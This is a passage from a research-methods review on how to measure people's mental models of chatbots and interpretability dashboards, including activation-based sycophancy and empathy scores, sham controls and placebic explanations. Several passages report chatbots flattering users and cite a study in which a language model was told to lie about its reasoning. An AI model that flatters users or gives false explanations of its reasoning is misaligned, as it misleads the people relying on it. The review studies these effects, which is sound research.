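In shorter versions, participants choose from several diagrams the one closest to their own view, or look for errors planted in an explanation. In another, called ShadowBox Lite, they list what is good and bad about a given explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. These versions are easier to run online, but choosing the right diagram from four is far easier for participants than drawing it.

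### Knowledge tests with an answer key

A keyed test is a set of questions whose answers the researchers have fixed in advance. It is quick to score, everyone answers the same questions, and the results can show what proportion of participants hold a particular belief. The main weakness is that people can guess. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets a quarter right on average.

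The confidence-weighted scoring in Kulesza's music study is one way to deal with guessing. Its range of −24 to +24 over six questions implies that each answer could add or subtract at most four points, depending on the person's confidence. Suppose two people each get three right and three wrong. If the first is sure of the right answers and doubtful about the wrong ones, gaining four points for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, the total is 12 − 3 = +9. If the second is sure of the wrong answers and doubtful about the right ones, the total is 3 − 12 = −9. An ordinary test would give both 3 out of 6, although the second person is much more likely to act on a mistake.

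A test can also be too easy. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) evaluated a web application that displays analyses of a language model's internals alongside explanations written by another AI model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the application's three pages. Those with the most experience of language models scored 100%, the intermediate group 98% and the novices 95%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (0.30, p = .23). Eidt and Feldhus interpret this and the small gap between groups as a sign that the system reduced barriers for novices.

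With nine questions, 95% means that novices got fewer than half a question wrong on average. The experienced students couldn't have scored any higher, so the test could hardly show that they understood more. The application may have explained everything very well, or the questions may have been easy for anyone who could read the page. A correlation of 0.30 in 18 people is also compatible with a fairly strong relationship. ELIA adds no new instrument, but its results are a good reason to try a test on a few people first and replace the questions that nobody gets wrong.

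### Predicting what the system will do

In a prediction test, participants see a new input and predict what the system will do with it. The lenders in Chromik's study answered eight such questions. Six showed a borrower and asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, and the other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would therefore get an average of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.87, answers correct. Researchers can also score how far off each prediction was. In the moderated group, the average error was 1.07 ranges, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

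Predicting what a system will do is close to what a mental model is for, and it doesn't require technical vocabulary, but it mainly tests functional models. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated factory well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They also cite work by St-Cyr and Burns, who found that people with better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, and adding a confidence rating and a short written reason to each prediction.

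The choice of inputs can change how accurate participants' mental models appear. Suppose participants have used an age panel and must predict its reading for the message "My grandchildren are visiting, what should I cook?" Nearly everyone will say "older adult", whether they think the panel reacts to words about old age or estimates the writer's age. The message "My grandmother is visiting, what should I cook?" is more informative because these two groups will answer differently. Researchers should choose such cases before the study and be able to justify them.

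Prediction tests are harder to run with chatbots than with loan models because a chatbot can answer the same message in different ways. If the question is whether a reply will flatter the user, researchers need to sample many replies to know the right answer. Karny and colleagues avoid this by using trait scores as the answer key, which makes their calibration error measure similar to a prediction test.

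People also reveal their expectations through what they do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can learn about people's mental models from records of how they play a game with an AI system, as well as from what they consciously report. These records are hard to interpret on their own, since a player may repeat a move either because of a theory about the AI or out of boredom.

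### PatchLens and the difference between knowing and feeling

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) used several of these instruments on the same people in their study of PatchLens, a website that lets people without a technical background examine the inside of large language models. PatchLens converts the activations at each layer into the closest words and arranges those words in a grid. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's and see the effect on the output. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but with "Paris" after the user drags in the right cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. PatchLens is closer to a lesson than to a dashboard, because people use it to study single prompts and not to hold conversations. But it displays readings from activations, and the paper includes every question in the knowledge test.

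The study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive visualisation of the architecture of GPT-2, a small, old language model. Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal AI training and randomly assigned them to one of the tools. They removed some participants, including four who had resubmitted the entry survey with different answers until they qualified, which left 32 for PatchLens and 29 for Transformer Explainer. Everyone used their tool, answered 13 multiple-choice questions, and then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain each of nine topics.

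One question is how a chatbot with a memory feature retrieves something from an earlier conversation. The right answer is that the app adds the old text to the input and the model stays the same. A wrong option is that the model periodically retrains itself on the user's conversations. That is close to Weaver's belief that the chatbot improved as it met more people, so this question might have detected that belief.

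| Outcome | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |

The PatchLens group got fewer answers right and felt that it understood slightly more, but the intervals for both differences include zero, so the study doesn't establish that PatchLens gave people a false sense of understanding. The test results are compatible with no difference and with Transformer Explainer users getting almost three more answers right, but they rule out a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question. Lincroft and colleagues rightly report the knowledge comparison as inconclusive and note that the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 2.20 questions.

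Within each group, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher on the test, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. The ratings were much worse at distinguishing between topics, and 15 of the 61 participants gave all nine topics the same rating. Participants had just taken the test when they rated themselves, but they had not seen their marks, and in Chromik's study an unmarked test did not reduce overconfidence. The self-ratings alone would have given no hint that Transformer Explainer might be the better teaching tool.

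#### How reliable the test was

A test is reliable if it would rank people in much the same way on another occasion. Researchers can estimate this from a single sitting by checking whether the people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual statistic is KR-20:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σpq / σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, p is the share of people who got a question right, q is the share who got it wrong, and σ² is the variance of the total scores (the standard deviation squared). If answers to different questions were unrelated, σ² would equal the sum of the pq values and KR-20 would be 0. If the same people tend to get questions right, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises toward 1. The PatchLens test had a KR-20 of .756, which is decent for 13 questions on nine topics.

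KR-20 also gives the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's score and the score they would average over many equivalent tests:

standard error of measurement = σ × √(1 − KR-20)

For PatchLens this was 1.53 questions, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 3.1. Someone who got 8 right could have a true score anywhere from 5 to 11, so the test is much too imprecise to judge individuals.

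Lincroft and colleagues point out that the difference between the groups was only 0.80 of the measurement error in one person's score. That comparison makes the test look worse than it was, because this error largely averages out over 30 people. About a quarter of the variance in scores was measurement error, and the confidence interval already includes it. A perfectly reliable test would have narrowed the interval by only about an eighth, so recruiting more people would have helped much more than improving the test.

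The self-ratings were more consistent than the test, with a Cronbach's alpha (the equivalent statistic for rating scales) of .95. But a questionnaire can be very reliable and still measure little of what people know, because someone who answers 4 to everything is perfectly consistent.

#### Whose vocabulary the test used

Three of the four answer options for one question, including the right one, mention the model's weights (its learned parameters). Transformer Explainer uses this word but the guided lessons in PatchLens do not, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea without recognising it in the answer. Removing this badly worded question, one of 13, shrinks the difference by about a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.91.

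In dashboard studies, familiarity with a term is especially easy to mistake for knowledge of the chatbot, because participants learn the dashboard's labels as they use it. Participants who have watched a line called "sycophancy" for ten minutes have an advantage on any question that contains the word, even if they have learned nothing about the chatbot. The control group needs questions in ordinary language, such as how likely the chatbot is to praise a bad idea.

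#### What a test beforehand would have added

Participants took the knowledge test only after using their tool, because the session was already about an hour long and seeing the questions beforehand might have influenced what people looked for. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the tools fair on average, but without a pretest the study can't show that anyone learned anything. PatchLens users got 57% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but most participants used generative AI several times a week and may already have known many of the answers.

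The groups also differed by chance at the start. The Transformer Explainer group was about two thirds of a standard deviation more interested in learning about AI, and the PatchLens group had seen more about AI in the media. Adjusting for both differences barely changed the estimate, but interest and media exposure are crude substitutes for a knowledge score. A short pretest with different questions on the same topics would have shown directly whether one group already knew more.

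Even a clear gain would not show whether 8 or 9 out of 13 is good. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from the threshold people use to judge it. A 90% success rate is poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines. The threshold for a chatbot user depends on what that user needs to know, so no statistic can set it.

#### Whether two readers saw the same thing

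Participants also wrote down what had been most helpful, what had been most confusing and what they would improve. Two of the paper's authors independently coded the resulting 183 answers. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The PatchLens coders reached 0.47, so they disagreed about half as much as chance would produce. Grouping similar codes raised this to 0.58. The coders then discussed the 107 of 183 answers they had coded differently until they agreed on each one. This produced a single set of counts, but another pair of coders might have settled on different ones.

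The coders' agreement varied widely between codes, and the paper reports it for each one. They agreed well on which answers were about seeing the model's process, which 47% of PatchLens users and 24% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned. They agreed no better than chance on which people struggled at first and then got used to the tool, so the percentages reported for that code (19% of PatchLens users and 3% of Transformer Explainer users) deserve very little weight. Lincroft and colleagues present all these percentages as descriptive and base no statistical claims on them.

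#### Thirteen philosophers and a loss of confidence

Before building PatchLens, the team ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used an early, code-based version of the word grid to examine a smaller language model. Most said afterwards that their understanding had grown. Confidence in explaining how a model produces text rose for some students and fell for others, and those whose confidence fell had started out the most confident. One of them, who had a background in computer science, reported understanding "a lot less about how LLMs work". Another reported being "now more aware of how confused I am".

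Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a correction rather than a loss, because the same students made competent observations. One student gave the model a list of male and female job titles ending in "pilot" and saw "steward" rank highly in several middle layers before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably for "copilot".

The interpretation is plausible, and it fits the illusion of explanatory depth. But people can make good observations with a tool without having accurate beliefs about how the model works, and nobody tested those beliefs. The pattern could also be partly statistical, because people who give an extremely high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nothing happens in between, and people at the top of a scale can't move up.

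A knowledge test before and after the workshop would have helped to show what a fall in confidence meant. If confidence fell while scores held steady or rose, the students had been overconfident. If both fell, the workshop had confused them. Some students may also have given up a wrong idea without finding a better one, a risk that Lincroft and colleagues recognise. Under Kulesza's scoring, that would count as progress, since a participant who still answers wrongly but is no longer sure goes from −4 to −1. This would be a modest benefit of a dashboard, but it would look like a failure if the study measured only self-rated confidence.

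### Which instrument supports which claim

| Claim about the dashboard | Instrument | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| People trust or like the chatbot more | Attitude scale | The same questions with and without the dashboard |
| People trust the right answers more | Trust rating for each answer | A record of which answers were good |
| People feel that they understand the chatbot better | Self-rated understanding | Wording that does not present the feeling as knowledge |
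| Some people hold a belief that nobody anticipated | Interview or thinking aloud | Neutral questions, plus two independent coders if researchers report counts |
| A given share of people hold a particular belief | Keyed question put to everyone | Wrong options based on real misunderstandings |
| People's beliefs became more accurate | Keyed test before and after | A comparison group and wording that favours neither group |
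| People can explain how the system works | Drawing or teach-back | An expert's version to compare with and a count of false statements |
| People can anticipate what the system will do | Prediction test on new inputs | Cases chosen in advance and the score expected from guessing |
| People became better judges of what they know | Keyed test with a confidence rating for each answer | Both measures before and after |

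## Choosing what the dashboard is compared with

A test score is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with. Suppose a panel shows a chatbot's sycophancy score and updates it after every message. Participants chat for ten minutes with the panel in view, then predict how the chatbot will respond to new messages, for example whether it will praise a bad business plan. They get 65% right. They may have learned this from the panel or from chatting, or they may have known it before the study.

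### Four ways to arrange the comparison

The simplest design tests one group before and after it uses the dashboard. If the same people's scores rise from 50% to 65%, prior knowledge can't explain the gain, but ten minutes of practice with the chatbot can. The first test may also have helped by revealing that the study was about flattery. Self-ratings, at least, can rise without a dashboard. In the 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues, people who never saw one still rated themselves better at predicting the chatbot at the end than at the start.

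Alternatively, everyone can use both interfaces, one after the other. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer participants. If people's scores with the two interfaces correlate at 0.5, it needs only about a quarter as many as a study with separate groups. However, the order of the interfaces could also explain a difference in scores. If the plain chat always comes first, as it apparently did in the TalkTuner study, people are more practiced and more tired by the time they reach the dashboard. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each interface.

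Counterbalancing fails when using one interface changes how people use the other, and a dashboard probably does this. Someone who has watched a sycophancy score for ten minutes has learned to look for flattery and may keep looking after the dashboard disappears. Suppose people who start with the plain chat score 50% there and then 65% with the dashboard, while people who start with the dashboard score 65% and then 62% in the plain chat. The averages are 65% with the dashboard and 56% without it, a difference of 9 points, but the difference is 15 points if we compare only the first interface each person used. The team could analyse only those first scores, but that would turn the study into a comparison of separate groups and discard half the data.

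Random assignment to separate groups avoids the problem. One group chats with the panel and the other without it, and everyone takes the test once. Both groups get the same practice and the same questions, so a difference between them can't come from either of those. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, chose separate groups for this reason. They suspect that an earlier study overrated explanations because its participants saw several versions and became familiar with the task. Separate groups require more people, and in a small study they can differ by chance, as the PatchLens groups did. Novelty could also still explain a difference, because a moving score is more interesting than a plain chat window and may make people follow the conversation more closely, whether or not the score is accurate.

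A baseline session makes the comparison between randomly assigned groups more precise. All participants use the plain chat and take a test before the researchers assign them to groups. If baseline and final scores correlate at r, adjusting for the baseline removes r² of the variation in final scores, so with a correlation of 0.5, a study can reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer people. Karny and colleagues used this design in 2026 and argue, correctly, that practice can't explain their results because all the groups had the same amount of it.

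Asking the questions twice can still affect the results, because people who have already rated a chatbot's sycophancy know what the second questionnaire will cover and may study the panel harder than an ordinary user would. The panel would then have a real effect, but only on people who have just taken a test. Researchers can check for this by letting a random half of each group skip the baseline (a Solomon four-group design), though this loses some of the precision that the baseline was meant to provide.

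### What the control group looks at

Participants who don't see the sycophancy score still need something on their screens. Each option in the table removes one more difference between them and the participants who see the real panel.

| Control screen | What both groups have | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty panel | The same chatbot and layout | The word "sycophancy", the moving score or its accuracy |
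| Definition of sycophancy | The above, plus a trait to watch for | The moving score or its accuracy |
| Sham score | The above, plus a moving score | The accuracy of the real score, or harm from the false one |

The best control depends on the question. A company deciding whether to add the panel to its product should compare it with the current chat window, because the company wants to know the panel's overall effect on users. If merely reading a definition of sycophancy makes people more alert, that counts as a benefit of the panel. A researcher who wants to know whether readings from activations improve people's mental models needs a sham panel, because only a sham separates the effect of the readings from the effect of everything that comes with them.

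### Explanations that carry no information

The worry about empty explanations comes from a photocopier experiment that Ellen Langer and others published in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people using a library copier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Langer called such explanations placebic. When more was at stake, people responded better to the informative reason than to the empty one.

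*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) repeated the idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app always recommended a salad for lunch. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to an app without explanations, ten to one with placebic explanations and ten to one with real ones. A placebic explanation read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version described how the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values.

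| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If explanations made no difference, fewer than 1 in 100 such studies would produce a split as uneven as 2 and 9. The salad result is weaker, since chance would produce a split of 0 and 4 about 9% of the time. The placebic text also had some content. One message promised the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad may have responded to this promise, since they said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

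In the study in the second row, eight people felt that they had understood an algorithm after reading text that told them nothing about it. The app was a mock-up with preset meals, so there was no algorithm, and even the real explanations described calculations that never took place. Using a blank screen as the control would therefore make almost any dashboard appear to improve self-rated understanding. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebic baseline, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given an explanation at all.

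Empty explanations don't always raise trust. In Papenmeier's study, which had 286 valid participants, people judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's labels shown. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw no highlighting, some saw the four words that had most influenced the label, and some saw four words chosen at random. With the 76% classifier, average trust was 2.6 with true highlights, 2.2 with random ones and 2.6 with none. Comparing only true and random highlights would have suggested that true explanations raise trust. Including the group without highlights shows that random highlights lowered trust and true ones made no difference. With the 97% classifier, average trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either kind.

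People with the 97% classifier reported the same trust on a questionnaire regardless of the highlights, but they acted differently. When the classifier was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 36% of cases with true highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Each person had only about one chance to do this, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. If the pattern is real, the true highlights made people more willing to accept the classifier's mistakes.

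In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), a language model suggested news headlines and explained its suggestions. People trusted it less when the researchers had told it to lie about its reasoning. The researchers didn't check whether the other explanations were true. Participants couldn't see the model's reasoning, so they must have reacted to how the false explanations read. Karny and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Valdemar Danry and others in which unfaithful explanations raised trust, so whether a false explanation raises or lowers trust probably depends on how plausible it is.

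An implausible explanation can lower people's opinion of the whole system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A sham sycophancy score that changes at random could likewise lower people's opinion of a chatbot. Because a sham score can either raise or lower trust, a study that uses one also needs a group that sees no score.

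### The introduction can change beliefs by itself

Somebody has to tell participants what a dashboard is before they use it, and that description may itself affect their mental models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. They differed in one segment, which presented language models as machines with internal mechanics, as tools for certain tasks or as companions with intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

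People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was about half a point for both cognitive capacities (5.00 and 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 and 1.62). Hardly anyone in any group thought that language models get tired or have other bodily states. The difference between groups remained after the researchers removed five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. The researchers found the same result in a second study of 604 people nine months later. In that study, people who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

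The machine and tool videos changed people's attitudes toward language models but not their ratings of the models' mental capacities. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), and both the tool and machine groups felt more confident about using language models than people who saw no video. People who watched any of the short videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' capacities than those who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47).

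A dashboard's introduction is usually shorter than these videos, so it may have a smaller effect, but it describes the chatbot that participants are about to rate. A team could introduce the sycophancy score as "how eager the AI is to please you", which suggests a companion, or as "how strongly the model's activations point towards flattering text", which suggests a machine. If only the panel group reads the description, the team can't tell whether the score or the description changed people's beliefs.

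Researchers can easily solve this by giving the control group the same introduction, including how the score is calculated, without showing them the score. In the MIT experiments, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, and the same team in 2026 defined the traits for their control groups but gave instructions for reading the display only to people who saw it. Their comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of the display and the instructions.

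### First impressions

Two people with the same panel and the same introduction may still form different mental models because of what happens in the first few minutes. Psychologists call the effect of early information on later judgments anchoring. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested it with 110 students, who used a system that searched cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The system recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Everyone checked the same rules, but one group started with rules that exposed the system's strengths and the other with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

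Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied more on what they saw for themselves. But they underestimated how well the system recognised what it was good at. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. A first impression can therefore improve people's work while making their mental models worse, or the reverse.

About half the students in each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each search result and the system's confidence in what it had detected. The explanations did not remove the effect of order. When the students predicted whether the system would match new images to a search, those with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those without 60.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations made students more confident in their predictions.

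A larger study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker order effects. In its two experiments, 713 people corrected the position of a box that an image classifier had supposedly drawn around a blurred face. In the first, the classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some participants and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The two groups gave it almost the same final rating for accuracy and trustworthiness, 3.06 out of 7 in one group and 3.13 in the other. The clearest order effect was that people who had seen many early errors agreed slightly less with misplaced boxes on difficult images. In the second experiment, people were told between sessions that the classifier had been updated, and its accuracy in one session did not affect how far they agreed with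 it in the next.

The kitchen study is probably the better guide to a sycophancy panel. Pesenti's participants judged one image after another and could often see where the face was. Chatbot users choose what to ask, as the students chose what to search for, and can't easily check a sycophancy score. If the first reading seems absurd, they might ignore the panel for the rest of the session. A team can reduce this variation by giving everyone the same opening exchange, or measure its effect by randomly assigning people to one of two openings.

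### A sham made from another conversation

A convincing sham for the sycophancy panel would replay the scores from someone else's conversation. Each person in the sham group would see scores recorded during one earlier chat with the same chatbot, advancing turn by turn. The score would move as often and as far as a real one, and both groups could get the same introduction word for word, so the groups would differ only in whether the score was based on their own conversation.

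Replayed scores can still be partly right, because if the chatbot is moderately sycophantic with nearly everyone, a stranger's scores will be roughly correct for most people. Papenmeier's random highlights had the same weakness. When the researchers gave their most accurate classifier only the four random words from each tweet, it still gave its original classification 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A dashboard team can run a similar check by calculating the participant's true scores in the background and measuring how much the replayed scores differ from them. If the difference is small, comparing the real dashboard with the sham tests only whether people benefit from seeing how the scores change during their own conversation.

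False scores can also pull people's answers away from the truth. Suppose the researchers use the chatbot's true trait scores as the answer key, and the average calibration error is 0.50 with the real panel, 0.60 with a definition and 0.70 with the sham. The real panel beats the sham by 0.20, but half of that gap exists because the sham made people's answers 0.10 worse than the definition did. Unlike a blank screen or a definition, a sham can also show whether people copy the scores they see. If the sham group's ratings closely follow the false scores, they are copying the panel rather than judging the chatbot themselves, and people with the real panel are probably doing the same.

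Participants may realise that the sham dashboard is fake, for example if its sycophancy score stays near zero while the AI praises them effusively. The final questionnaire should therefore ask how well the readings seemed to match the conversation. Researchers should decide beforehand how to analyse suspicious participants, because removing them only from the sham group would undo the random assignment.

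A sham deceives people, so the team needs approval from an ethics board and must debrief participants afterwards. In the debriefing, the team should explain that the scores came from another person's conversation and why the study needed them, and let participants withdraw their data. The team should also correct any false belief that could hurt participants. If someone asked for advice about their savings while the panel showed a reassuringly low score, they need to know that the score had nothing to do with that advice, and showing them their real scores would help.

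The debriefing has to come after the last measurement, which makes a sham panel awkward in a study with a one-month follow-up, since participants who see it would spend the month believing false readings. Researchers could warn everyone at the start that some panels may not show real readings, but people with the real panel would then trust it less than ordinary users would.

None of the four main studies compared its dashboard with a sham one. TalkTuner used an ordinary chat window, the two MIT experiments used trait definitions, and PatchLens used another teaching tool. The lack of a sham matters most for findings about attitudes. The 2025 MIT participants trusted their chatbots more when they had the display, and TalkTuner's participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat. But Eiband's volunteers also trusted an app more after reading explanations with almost no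 content, so an impressive chart with meaningless numbers might have produced some or all of the same effect.

The lower calibration error in the 2026 experiment is harder to attribute to a placebo, because participants' ratings had to get closer to scores that the researchers calculated separately from their answers. But participants could have learned the usual range of such scores from the chart, even if it had shown a stranger's scores, and adjusted their ratings to match. The lack of a sham matters least for PatchLens, because both of its groups used an unfamiliar tool that showed real information about a language model.

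## Two randomized experiments with displayed trait scores

In two experiments at the MIT Media Lab, Karny and colleagues showed some participants a chart of a chatbot's traits and gave the others only a list of definitions. In the 2025 experiment, people with the chart found it helpful and reported more trust in the chatbot, but they didn't design it any differently. In the 2026 experiment, people with a chart rated the chatbot's traits more accurately than people without one. The team measured accuracy against trait scores it calculated from the chatbot's activations, so the finding depends on how accurate those scores are.

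### How the team calculates a trait score

For the 2026 experiment, the team first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write five pairs of opposite system prompts for each trait. A system prompt is the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One empathy prompt instructed the chatbot to respond with compassion and genuine care, and its opposite instructed it to focus only on facts and dismiss the user's emotional state. The chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 40 questions under each prompt, such as how it would support a close friend who had just lost their job, which produced 400 replies per trait.

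A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed the trait. The team kept replies to the empathetic prompts if they scored at least 50 and replies to the unempathetic prompts if they scored at most 50. For each side, it averaged the chatbot's activations over the replies it had kept, then subtracted one average from the other:

v = average for empathetic replies − average for unempathetic replies

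The result, v, is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and it defines a direction. To score a chatbot, the team takes its current activations, a, and calculates how far they lie along that direction. Mathematicians call this a projection:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

a · v is a weighted sum of the activations, as in TalkTuner's probes, with the numbers in v as the weights. Dividing by ‖v‖², the sum of the squared weights, scales the score so that the average empathetic reply always scores 1 more than the average unempathetic reply.

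Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the team rescales them. They simulate conversations using prompts that push each trait to its extremes and record the highest and lowest scores. They then divide positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.3 for empathy appears on the chart as 30% "empathetic", and a score of −0.3 as 30% "unempathetic".

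Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the average for empathetic replies is (2, 0) and the average for unempathetic replies is (−2, −3), then v = (4, 3) and ‖v‖² = 16 + 9 = 25. A chatbot with activations (1, 2) gets a raw score of (4 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 25 = 0.40. The table includes two more chatbots and uses an assumed range of −1.60 to 0.80 for the raw scores of the simulated conversations.

| Activations | Raw score | Reading on the chart |
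|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.40 | Empathetic, 50% |
| (−2, −4) | −0.80 | Unempathetic, 50% |
| (1, −2) | −0.08 | Unempathetic, 5% |

The first two chatbots get the same percentage, although one raw score is twice as far from zero as the other. More seriously, the chart calls the chatbot in the last row unempathetic, even though its score of −0.08 is closer to the average for empathetic replies in this example (0.32) than to the average for unempathetic ones (−0.68). This happens because neither the projection nor the rescaling moves zero to the midpoint between the two averages. The sign of a real score can mislead in the same way, especially when the score is close to zero.

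In 2025 the team used a smaller chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and computed the scores from its activations at the end of the system prompt. The scores were therefore forecasts of its behaviour, made before it had written anything. They also depended on features of the prompt that have little to do with behaviour. Shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer prompts with equivalent content, so a user who cut a wordy prompt in half might have seen the chatbot's empathy score rise. The scores were stable only when people wrote in complete, properly punctuated sentences.

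### Eighty people design a companion

For the 2025 experiment, Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They asked each person to design an AI companion that could give emotional support in difficult times. Participants chose an avatar, wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters and predicted how strongly the companion would show each of eight traits.

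After that, 42 people clicked a button to see the trait scores for their prompt, and the other 38 saw definitions of the traits. The scores appeared in a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges around the avatar, with longer wedges for higher scores. Desirable traits were in a green sector, potentially harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot they had created. They could change the prompt at any time, but this restarted the conversation.

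| Average per person | Definitions only (38) | Chart (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Satisfaction with the finished character, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was significant (p = .042), and trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other over the session. The chart also had no significant effect on how the chatbots' traits changed between people's first and last prompts. People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helping them understand the chatbot's behaviour and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

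Participants had little reason to revise their prompts. Both groups were very satisfied with their characters, and the averages imply that at least a third of participants wrote only one prompt. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, because almost any sensible prompt for emotional support produces a kind and harmless chatbot. This is plausible, and a later study could test it by asking people to fix a prompt known to produce flattery. Several participants also said they had run out of time.

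The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour either. The experiment didn't measure whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart and weren't asked to predict them again in the final questionnaire. Adding a second set of eight ratings there would have measured this.

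In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn says one of the most interesting findings is that trust rose while designs stayed the same, and he concludes that transparency alone is not enough. The paper also raises the question of whether more trust is desirable when people are no better at predicting what a chatbot will do. If the display did raise trust without improving predictions, a company could use it to make a bad chatbot more appealing.

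### Were participants too optimistic?

At the start, all 80 people predicted the chatbots' trait scores. Each of the eight traits has two labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", which makes 16 labels. None of the chatbots scored above zero for "toxic", so the team left that label out. Predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the remaining 15 labels, which is the paper's most quoted result.

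Karny and colleagues describe the pattern as optimism, meaning that people overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. When an MIT interviewer raised this interpretation, Pataranutaporn spoke of a "blind spot" and suggested that people have trouble noticing problems in an AI system that presents itself as a warm friend or coach. The table sorts the 15 labels by result.

| Kind of label | Overestimated | Underestimated | No significant difference |
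|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest | Respectful | Social |
| Potentially harmful | Antisocial | Sycophantic | Unempathetic, hallucinatory, discouraging |
| Neutral | Funny, casual | Formal, serious | None |

The claim about desirable traits mostly holds, and the errors were large, with d between 0.74 and 1.19 for the four overestimated traits. But only sycophancy, which people underestimated (d = −0.42), supports the claim about harmful traits. People overestimated how antisocial their chatbots would be (d = 0.23) and were about right on the other three. The largest error was on a neutral trait, seriousness, which people greatly underestimated (d = −1.82). Optimism doesn't explain why people would expect their chatbots to be funnier or less respectful than they were.

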